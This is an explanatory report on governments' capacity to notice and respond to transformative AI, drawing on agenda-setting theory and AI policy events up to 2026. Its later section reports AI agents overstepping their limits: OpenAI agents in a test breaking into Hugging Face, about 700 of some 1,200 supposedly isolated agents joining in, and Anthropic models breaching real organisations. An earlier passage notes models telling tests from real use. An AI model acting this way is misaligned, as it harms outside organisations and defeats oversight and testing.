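# Institutional capacity of governments to respond to transformative AI

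## What a government needs in order to respond to transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This defines AI by its effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. People usually define a related idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by ability. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. AGI would very likely be transformative, and a narrower system that automated only scientific research might be too.

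No existing AI system has had transformative effects, but officials can test and regulate today's frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. A model that counted as frontier two years ago no longer does.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through its people, money, information, legal powers and organisation. It is different from willingness. A government may have the inspectors and legal powers to regulate an industry but choose not to, perhaps because it thinks regulation would give a rival country the lead. Another may badly want to act when the companies and chips are in someone else's jurisdiction. Negele and colleagues judge that Europe, which is partly in this position, has only limited leverage over the AI supply chain.

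Unwillingness and incapacity look the same from the outside, because in both cases the government does nothing, but they need different remedies. Hiring fifty engineers does nothing if a government has decided against acting, and a minister's support achieves little without anyone to enforce what the minister signs. Incapacity can also cause unwillingness, since a ministry with no technical staff may be unwilling to act because nobody in it can see the problem.

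### Five steps, and how each one fails

To respond to a new technology, a government has to notice the problem, attend to it, understand it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, illustrate all of these needs. When the first plane crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed immediately. Within about five weeks, its staff had estimated that the flight-control software, left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft, but it warned pilots instead and waited for Boeing to fix the software. When a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, other countries' regulators grounded the aircraft first, and the FAA followed three days after the crash. Checking the fix then took 20 months. The FAA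 had also understood the aircraft less well than it appeared to, because it had delegated much of the original safety approval to Boeing's own employees.

A government can easily notice a crash, but the first people to see a new AI capability work inside the companies, so it needs some channel to them. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, 11 weeks of access to its internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was possible. But before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport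 väcker skräck*, a Swedish news item, mentions demands that at least the US Congress should see the full text. A legislature that depends on a company inviting in an outside group can fail to notice a new capability even if no one in the legislature makes a mistake.

Policy attention is the time and effort that officials and politicians give to an issue. Time spent on one issue is unavailable for others, and most theories of agenda-setting start from this constraint. A government can know about a problem for years without giving it enough attention, because a war or an election keeps occupying the same few people, or because nobody senior enough to push the issue is responsible for it.

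To understand AI, a government needs staff who can tell a strong result from a weak one. Governments have set up testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, but their budgets are far smaller than those of the companies they test. The usual failure is that governments' understanding lags behind the technology. Thirty countries back the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific summary written for policymakers, and its first edition came out in January 2025. By October its leaders were publishing an early update because a yearly document could not capture the pace of change, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which is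 a worse problem because testers could miss a dangerous capability altogether.

To make decisions, a government needs legal authority and someone prepared to use it. Votes, clearances and budget cycles slow decisions down, and political scientists call such obstacles institutional friction. Reorganising government would not remove another difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI's risks arrives slowly while the systems improve quickly. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

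To carry out a decision, a government needs inspectors, money already in the budget and a way to compel companies that refuse to comply. Much AI policy provides little of this. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun turning some of them into law. A government that relies only on a company's promise has nothing to enforce if the company abandons it.

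A failure at any step in this sequence can stop a response. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has an 80% chance of completing each step in time. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. This treats the steps as independent, which they aren't, since a disaster can produce notice, attention and political will in the same week. But the delays do add up. If a government takes four months to notice a problem, six to agree on what it is, and fourteen to pass and staff a rule, its response takes two years.

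### What delay costs

How much two years matters depends on how fast the technology moves, and the measure most often used for this comes from METR. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled humans take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this for public models.

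METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Estimates from 2026 are shorter. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. UK AISI gave 4.2 months in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using METR's stricter horizon of 80% success, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in June, in *When AI builds itself*. METR published a new update on 20 November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) again gives four months for METR's original plot. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives the shortest of these estimates, about 3.5 months for the trend since 2024.

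If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power *t/d* in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles three times in a year, so a rule written a year ago was designed for one-eighth of the current capability. Over a two-year budget cycle, the capability doubles six times, growing by a factor of 64.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
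|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 11 times | 116 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |

Suppose officials draft a rule for models that can complete one-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks models can complete keeps doubling every four months. A year later, the rule would have to cover models that can complete a full working day's task. By the end of the budget cycle, it would have to cover models that can complete tasks requiring more than a week and a half of work.

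Governments need to be able to revise a rule quickly, even if they write it for the models that will exist when it takes effect. Planning for future models helps, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* similarly advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point on it. But small errors in the slope grow over time. If an official plans two years ahead using a seven-month doubling time, and the true figure is four months, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about six.

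The exact numbers are not very reliable. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the best models had reached that range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026) of METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month rate. Part of the problem is that METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities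 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks but also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

An eightfold increase in task length also does not mean an eightfold increase in difficulty, let alone in danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

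The more serious objection is that METR's tasks aren't much like real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them automatically and that none involves dealing with other agents. AI does perform worse when measured on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already reached 50% success on three-hour METR tasks in August 2025, so by this rough comparison, performance on real research trails the benchmark by more than a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this gap is widening. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

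The four-month figure is therefore best used for work whose results a computer can check, such as coding. An agency worried about AI writing attack software has reason to plan around that figure. One worried about office jobs probably has more time, though nobody has a comparably long data series for ordinary office work. Even if the doubling time is the older seven months, a two-year-old rule is off by a factor of 11.

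### How long governments have

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Negele and colleagues find AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. In June 2026, the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which surveys specialists and practised forecasters, was 2050. That forecast used a demanding definition of AGI and assumed that AGI arrives before 2100.

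The kind of capacity a government needs depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, a government will respond with its current staff and laws, since no budget cycle will finish in time. If it arrives in 2050, there is time to build new agencies, and the main danger is designing them around the wrong technology.

People also start from opposite views of what governments are like. Many who follow AI think governments are too slow and distracted to matter. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) makes the typical argument that AI is increasingly disrupting institutions faster than they can adapt, and that they would need more than a decade to absorb the AI already in use even if all progress stopped today. The time governments take to act supports this view.

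Others hold that governments routinely act fast once a threat is obvious. *Introducing AI 2027* presents a scenario, which forecasters published in April 2025, in which the US government recognises the threat in early 2027, perhaps after seeing what AI can do in cyberwarfare, and quickly gives the AI companies something like the role of defence contractors. A scenario isn't evidence, but there is real evidence of fast action, at least for aircraft, in the case of the 737 MAX, which regulators around the world grounded within days of its second crash. They could do that because they already had the power to ground aircraft, and because everybody understands what it means when a second new airliner crashes.

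No warning about AI has yet been that plain. METR's findings about Anthropic were about as direct a signal as outsiders had received by late 2026, and informed readers still disagreed about them. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 largely because of the findings. The commentary *Quickly, There's No Time* also took them seriously but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. An official who wanted to wait until the threat was plain could have read both and still decided to wait.

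## How problems gain and lose government attention

Officials waiting for a clearer warning about AI have many other problems to work on, and sending them more information may not help. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, the economist Herbert Simon (1971) argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He criticised a US State Department plan to handle a surge in diplomatic cables by printing them faster, when diplomats already had more cables than they could read.

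Simon argued that an information system helps only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Many proposals for informing governments about AI would fail this test. Another briefing leaves a minister less time for the others, whereas an analyst who reads forty briefings and passes on a single page saves the minister time.

### Why public concern fades

Americans' concern about the environment surged around the first Earth Day in 1970. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which assumes that a solution is within reach. As people learn what the solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the problem, they get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to a newer problem. The old one remains largely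 unsolved and occasionally regains attention.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited many other people, and was dull to watch once the novelty wore off. Warnings about future AI systems fit this description fairly well, since many people use AI products and few have so far been seriously harmed by them.

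A short burst of public concern can still have lasting effects. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's idea on the organisations that governments create, and found that organisational activity in a policy area peaked either during the peak of public concern or just after it. Governments later replaced these organisations more often than they left them alone. An agency created when the public is alarmed, or its replacement, may therefore keep working on the problem after the public has lost interest.

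Downs described one problem at a time, while *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) describes how problems compete with each other. Newspapers have limited space and committees have limited hearing days, and Hilgartner and Bosk call such limits the "carrying capacity" of a public arena. The number of problems that the public discusses therefore depends on the size of the arenas, however many harms exist. Success in one arena helps in others, because journalists watch legislators and legislators read the news. A problem also needs fresh drama to stay in an arena. Scientists had warned about global warming for years, for example, but much of the American public noticed only during the heat and drought of summer 1988.

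### Policy windows and focusing events

Governments ignore many problems that alarm the public, and they sometimes act on problems that don't. John Kingdon tried to explain the difference in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently of each other:

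- **Problems.** Officials come to see some condition as a problem because of a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme.
- **Policies.** Specialists develop proposals, often for years, and often before they have a problem to attach them to.
- **Politics.** Elections, new administrations and swings in the national mood change what politicians will support.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a policy can pass. Kingdon's cases include the health maintenance organisation, a type of prepaid medical plan. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted a health initiative that would restrain costs without much new spending. Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minnesota who had been working on prepaid plans, offered officials a proposal for one, along with the name. Congress passed a law to support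 such plans in 1973. Kingdon calls people like Ellwood policy entrepreneurs, and much of their work is preparing proposals before anyone asks for them. They can anticipate some windows, such as the expiry of a law that Congress has to renew, but an accident or a resignation can open one without notice.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at virtually the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents by looking at who testified to Congress afterwards and what they talked about.

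Whether a disaster led to policy change depended less on the amount of damage than on who was ready to argue for change. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for better building standards and more research. Hurricanes did comparable damage, but no similar organised community pressed for change after them, and Congress mostly discussed relief. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups and legislators already had bills left over from more than a decade of deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 led to less change, because supporters of nuclear power took it as proof that the safety systems worked and opponents took it as proof that they didn't.

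A plane crash meets all of Birkland's conditions, but an AI system's misbehavior inside a company's test environment, which the company discloses weeks later, meets few of them. Outsiders then learn of the misbehavior and the company's explanation at the same time, so they have less room to define the problem themselves.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones combined these ideas in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their account, a government deals with thousands of issues at once by delegating most of them to subsystems, which are small groups of officials, committee members, companies and experts who specialise in a subject. The subsystems work in parallel, so farm subsidies and aviation safety can get attention at the same time, while presidents and party leaders work serially, taking up only one or two big matters at a time.

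Policy inside a subsystem changes slowly. The members mostly agree on what the issue is about, and when someone pushes for a different approach, the others push back, which engineers call negative feedback. Occasionally an issue reaches the top of government. New participants arrive with a different idea of what is at stake, their success attracts others, and feedback becomes positive, so each change makes the next easier. Policy can then change more in a year than it had in the previous twenty. A new subsystem usually forms around the result, and change slows again. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology.

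Their best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled nuclear policy, and most Americans who thought about nuclear power associated it with cheap, modern electricity. Opponents then began raising safety concerns with courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Orders for new reactors had collapsed by the middle of the decade, several years before the Three Mile Island accident, so policy can change abruptly without a focusing event.

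*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) turns this into a general argument about information. A government underreacts to most signals because no senior official is looking at them. When one finally looks, the government has years of neglected signals to catch up on, and it overreacts to some of them.

### A model of friction, with numbers

Limited attention is one reason for this pattern, and the rules of government are another. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, illustrate the role of rules with Social Security, the US pension system. Congress amended it heavily in 1939 but made only two very minor adjustments in the next decade, although two presidents urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Congress finally raised benefits by 77% in 1950. Inflation-adjusted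 spending grew by 3% in the year before the reform, 25% in the next year and 37% in the year after that.

Jones and his co-authors compare this to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while strain builds up, and then the plates suddenly slip a long way. In their notation, an institution without friction responds to a signal *S* with a change in policy *R* = β*S*, where β is the benefit of acting on the signal. If acting has a cost *C*, the response is *R* = β*S* − *C*, and policy doesn't change until β*S* is larger than *C*.

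Suppose the pressure for a new policy grows by one unit every month. A government that faces no friction changes its policy by one unit every month. A second government has to get through votes, clearances and a budget cycle, so it acts only when six units of pressure have accumulated. It does nothing for five months and changes its policy by six units in the sixth. After ten years both governments have changed policy by 120 units, but the first made 120 small changes, while the second made 20 large ones and no change in the other 100 months. The second government's policy is also an average of 2.5 units behind at the end of a month.

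Real pressure varies more than this, and governments make small routine adjustments, such as raising a budget with inflation, in months when they otherwise do nothing. The result across many issues with different thresholds is a large number of tiny changes, a few huge ones, and fewer medium-sized ones than one might expect.

Political scientists measure this shape with a statistic called kurtosis. They take each change's distance from the average change, raise it to the fourth power, average the results and divide by the square of the variance. Because of the fourth power, a change ten times as far from the average counts 10,000 times as much, so a few extreme changes push the figure up sharply. The normal distribution, the bell curve that heights roughly follow, has a kurtosis of 3. In the example, kurtosis rises with the threshold:

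| Threshold | Months without change, in ten years | Number and size of moves | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 100 | 20 moves of 6 | 4.2 |
| 12 units | 110 | 10 moves of 12 | 10.1 |
| 24 units | 115 | 5 moves of 24 | 22.0 |

With a threshold of 24, a very large change comes every two years. If monthly changes followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, a change that far from the average would come less than once in 500,000 months. An official who watched such a government for a year and a half and assumed a normal distribution would conclude that it never acts.

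### What the measurements show

Baumgartner and Jones set up the Policy Agendas Project to count what governments pay attention to, so that researchers could test whether real institutions behave like this. Its coders put every congressional hearing, law and executive order, along with news stories, into one of about 19 major topics, such as health or defence. Researchers then calculate how much the count for each topic changed from one year to the next. If Congress held 24 hearings on health in one year and 12 in the next, the change is −50%. Another method uses each topic's share of the agenda, so a rise in health from 10% to 12% of all hearings counts as +20%. Researchers pool these changes across topics and years, which gives 1,007 yearly changes from 41,977 House hearings.

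The topics are broad, so they can obscure growing attention to a new issue. Many AI hearings would go into a category that also covers space, science and communications, where a fall in hearings about broadcasting could offset a rise in hearings about AI.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen ranked American institutions by how hard it is to get a decision out of them, and predicted that the harder ones would show more kurtosis. They measured these values:

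| Series | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 3 |
| House elections | 3.7 |
| Senate elections | 4.5 |
| Presidential elections | 5.9 |
| Stock market, daily returns | 7.6 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* stories on politics | 10.2 |
| Stories in *Congressional Quarterly* | 23.5 |
| Laws | 23.8 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 |
| House hearings | 29.3 |
| Federal budget outlays | 59.6 |
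| Federal budget authority | 85.3 |

Every value is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. The averages rise in the order the theory predicts, from about 6 for elections, markets and general news to about 23 for the lawmaking process and 72 for budgets. Even the stock market is well above 3, although investors can sell shares without anyone's permission. Some of the abrupt change must therefore come from how people pay attention, and better procedures would not remove it.

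The theory fits less well within the groups. A law needs both houses of Congress and the president, and a hearing needs only a committee, yet hearings have the higher kurtosis. Executive orders even look slightly smoother than newspaper coverage. Because a few extreme cases can dominate kurtosis, Jones and colleagues left out changes above 1,000% and ran a second test, which estimates how quickly large changes become rare. On that test, laws have the longest tail of the lawmaking series, executive orders come next, and hearings rank below both. This order fits the theory, but it makes executive orders one of the roughest parts of lawmaking, when by kurtosis they are the smoothest.

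They also found that governments enter new policy areas in a rush and withdraw from old ones more gradually. This finding looks solid for budgets, but for hearings and laws the difference mostly disappears when the researchers use shares of the agenda instead of counts.

The broader result has held up outside the United States. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) found that friction increased at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Comparing stages within each country is a better test than comparing countries, because the institutions within one country face the same events.

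Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues argued in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) that budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a change always makes it rarer by the same factor. If changes of 40% are a quarter as common as changes of 20%, then changes of 80% are a quarter as common as changes of 40%. They thought the general form comes from how people and organisations process information, while the exact numbers depend on a country's institutions.

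"Law" is probably too strong a word. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, points out that other distributions can also produce the usual evidence, a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. He used a stricter method to reanalyse 204 budget changes from a related study by Breunig and Jones. He could not rule out a power law, but three other curves fitted about equally well, and only 60 of the changes in total outlays were large enough to use. The choice of curve matters little for planning a budget, because all four allow far more extreme changes than a bell curve does. It matters more for estimating the chance of a change larger than any on record.

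Researchers also disagree about how to measure punctuation. Many now use L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that works better with small samples. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of 0.123. Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, compared L-kurtosis with two other measures on the budgets of all 55 counties in West Virginia. When counties were ranked by punctuation, switching to the Gini coefficient moved the average county by only 3 or 4 places, while switching to a measure based on the t-distribution moved it by 14 or 15.

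Workman and Thomas's county data also show that spending can jump for reasons that have little to do with attention. The most extreme changes occurred in both flourishing counties and very poor ones such as McDowell. Workman and Thomas suggest that a poor county's spending barely changes most of the time because the county has no spare money, and that it jumps when a state or federal grant arrives. Percentages exaggerate such jumps when the starting amount is small. One county's spending on capital projects rose by 1.4 million percent, and they dropped it from part of the analysis.

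### Whether the theory can predict anything

The theory gives officials little help in predicting which problem will come up next, or when. Jones and colleagues accept this, and compare their position to that of seismologists, who know how often earthquakes of each size occur but can't predict a particular one.

The idea of policy windows has a more serious problem. Analysts usually infer that a window was open because a policy passed, so the window explains almost nothing about why it passed. In the 1940s, Congress went a decade without expanding Social Security, even though the problem was familiar, members had written the bills, and the president was in favour. Expansion would even have raised money for the war, because contributions would have come in long before most pensions were paid. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen write that a window of opportunity existed. One can reply that some part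 of the political stream must have been missing, but if the only evidence for that is that the bill failed, nobody could have used the theory to predict the result.

The distributions have a similar weakness, because several mechanisms produce the same shape. For instance, people copy each other, and the resulting fads, which researchers call cascades, also produce long quiet periods and sudden jumps. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen say that their method can't easily separate cascades from friction. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues more generally, in his notes on *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series*, that a pattern is weak evidence for a favoured mechanism when many others produce it too, and that researchers should look for consequences that the others don't share.

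Defenders of punctuated equilibrium have tried to show that institutional friction, and not only bandwagons, produces sudden policy changes. Their best evidence is that budgets change more abruptly than laws, and laws more abruptly than newspaper coverage, which bandwagons don't obviously explain. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, examined Belgium's parliament and media and found that friction and cascades each contributed independently. The pattern also doesn't seem to be an artifact of the data. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014), a conference paper on the US federal budget, reports that removing potentially misleading series hardly changes the distribution, and that statistical models predicting budget jumps still give similar results.

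This research gives good support to the claim that friction makes policy change abruptly, but little to the claim that anyone can recognise a policy window while it is open. Someone who promises a government or a donor that next year will be the right time for an AI law is relying on political judgement, which may be good, rather than on this research.

The research supports preparing early, even though no one can predict exactly when governments will act. If they change policy very little for long periods and then a great deal within a few months, they will probably use whatever proposals and specialists exist at that time. Jones and colleagues also suggest allowing regular small disruptions, much as frequent small fires stop fuel from building up in a forest. Requiring lawmakers to review a law every year would be one way to do that, provided they still have attention to spare when the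 review is due.

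## How AI reached the political agenda, 2022 to 2026

Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI went from a specialists' subject to one that candidates for governor argued over. How far it rose on the political agenda depends on the measure used.

Most of the counts come from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Two chapters of the index are used here. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) covers mentions of AI in legislatures, and *Policy and Governance* (2026) covers hearings and laws. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers the bills that US state legislators introduced.

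| What researchers counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislative proceedings | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) |
| AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings | 5 (2017) | 102 (2025) |
| State bills on AI in the private sector, introduced | 86 (2023) | 589 (2025) |
| AI laws passed by US states | fewer than 10 (2020) | 150 (2025) |
| AI laws passed by G20 countries | 0 (2016) | 11 (2025) |

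Mentions grew more than ninefold from 2016 to 2024, but they are the weakest evidence here. The 2024 total averages about 25 mentions per country, and a mention may be a passing remark in a debate about something else. The series ends in 2024 because the 2026 edition has no section on mentions.

Hearings are better evidence, because committees have few hearing days and a hearing on AI takes time from other subjects. The witness lists also indicate whom legislators listen to. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group, while academia's share fell to 15%. In 2025, about 38 witnesses came from companies and 15 from universities.

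Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so the rise from 86 to 589 bills mostly shows that politicians wanted a position on AI. Dividing the 150 state laws by the 589 bills would not give a success rate, because the bills cover only the private sector and the laws cover any use of AI.

Laws are decisions, but counting them has problems. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), researchers find them by searching legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning" and checking the results. Each law counts once, however much it does. California's SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, is one of 20 AI laws the state passed in 2025. China appears with one law in ten years, although its regulators issued mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated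 content in March 2025. The European Union's AI Act doesn't appear under any country.

Despite these flaws, the counts fit the research on friction fairly well. The US Congress passed 25 AI laws in the ten years to 2025, more than any other G20 legislature, and American states passed six times as many in 2025 alone.

### Which arguments won attention

A count of mentions doesn't show what people said about AI. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied this for the years just before ChatGPT. He used Kingdon's three streams to analyse 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government had collected between 2016 and 2020.

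Ethics came up very often in the documents, but the events and statistics they cited as reasons to act were mostly about the economy or competition with other countries. General statements about ethics often led to no specific policy, so in Kingdon's terms, ethics entered the problem stream but mostly did not reach the policy stream. Schiff suggests that officials may have found the available ethical proposals technically unworkable or hard to accept, or that agencies lacked the room to adopt them.

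Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) examines whether politicians pick up the public's concerns about AI. He compared about five million public Twitter messages about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and the start of 2021. He tested whether past public messages helped predict what politicians posted next, after accounting for the politicians' own past messages. They did for AI in general, but when he separated the messages by argument, only the public's economic arguments helped predict politicians' posts, not its ethical ones.

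This is weaker evidence than his field experiment on state legislators, because the public and politicians may both have been reacting to the same news, with the public reacting faster. His three categories were also economic, geopolitical and ethical, so there was no separate category for the danger of losing control of an advanced AI system.

That danger had reached Congress by 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the safety of frontier models and workers' welfare among the likely priorities, alongside data centres, cybersecurity, civil rights and national security. The list is one firm's forecast rather than a measurement, but it suggests that safety and jobs are now the subject of bills, as ethics was not in Schiff's documents.

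Competition remained the argument that presidents acted on. An executive order in January 2025 rescinded earlier federal directives on AI, and another in December sought to limit state AI laws. The stated aim of both was American dominance in AI.

### Five warnings, and what governments did within 90 days

One way to judge how governments respond is to take each major warning, ask how officials learned of it, and look for an official act in the next 90 days. The window is arbitrary but long enough for a hearing, an order or an inquiry.

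OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and governments learned of it when the public did. On 26 January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged the House to focus on AI. On the same day the US standards agency, NIST, published a framework for managing AI risks. Congress had ordered the framework two years earlier, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. On 30 March, 120 days after the release, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The United States and the United Kingdom founded their testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, in November 2023, almost a year after the release.

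The next warning came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix security flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic said it was already discussing the model's cyber capabilities with US officials. In May, UK AISI published its estimate of how fast AI's cyber capabilities were growing, and in June, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models. Both came within 90 days of the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't show that Mythos prompted either.

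Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

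Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI about eight weeks after the disclosure, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The White House Accord (a voluntary agreement with six companies) and the announcement of the Super Intelligence Force also came within 90 days of the disclosure. None of these put a new legal duty on the developer.

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest cases about three months after they happened. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. At the end of that month an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed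 an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it does not appear to have been a response to the summer's incidents.

The fifth warning involved a government's own system, the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. If the 90 days start with the event, the government had six left. It could not have responded sooner unless its own staff had spotted the access, however many engineers or legal powers it had.

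These delays matter because officials and the public learn of a focusing event, in Birkland's sense, at the same time. They did learn of ChatGPT together, but it had done no sudden, visible harm. The 2026 breaches did harm, but outsiders learned of them piecemeal, and in the Medicare case the company knew first and chose when to tell the government. A law requiring companies to report incidents within days would therefore both inform regulators and make the next incident harder to ignore.

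The 90-day test favours quick, cheap acts. An inquiry or a resolution easily fits within 90 days, but a new agency almost never would. Applied to ChatGPT's release, the test counts a resolution written by a chatbot but misses the two testing bodies that followed.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many commentators attributed the result partly to AI. Most relied on an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major".

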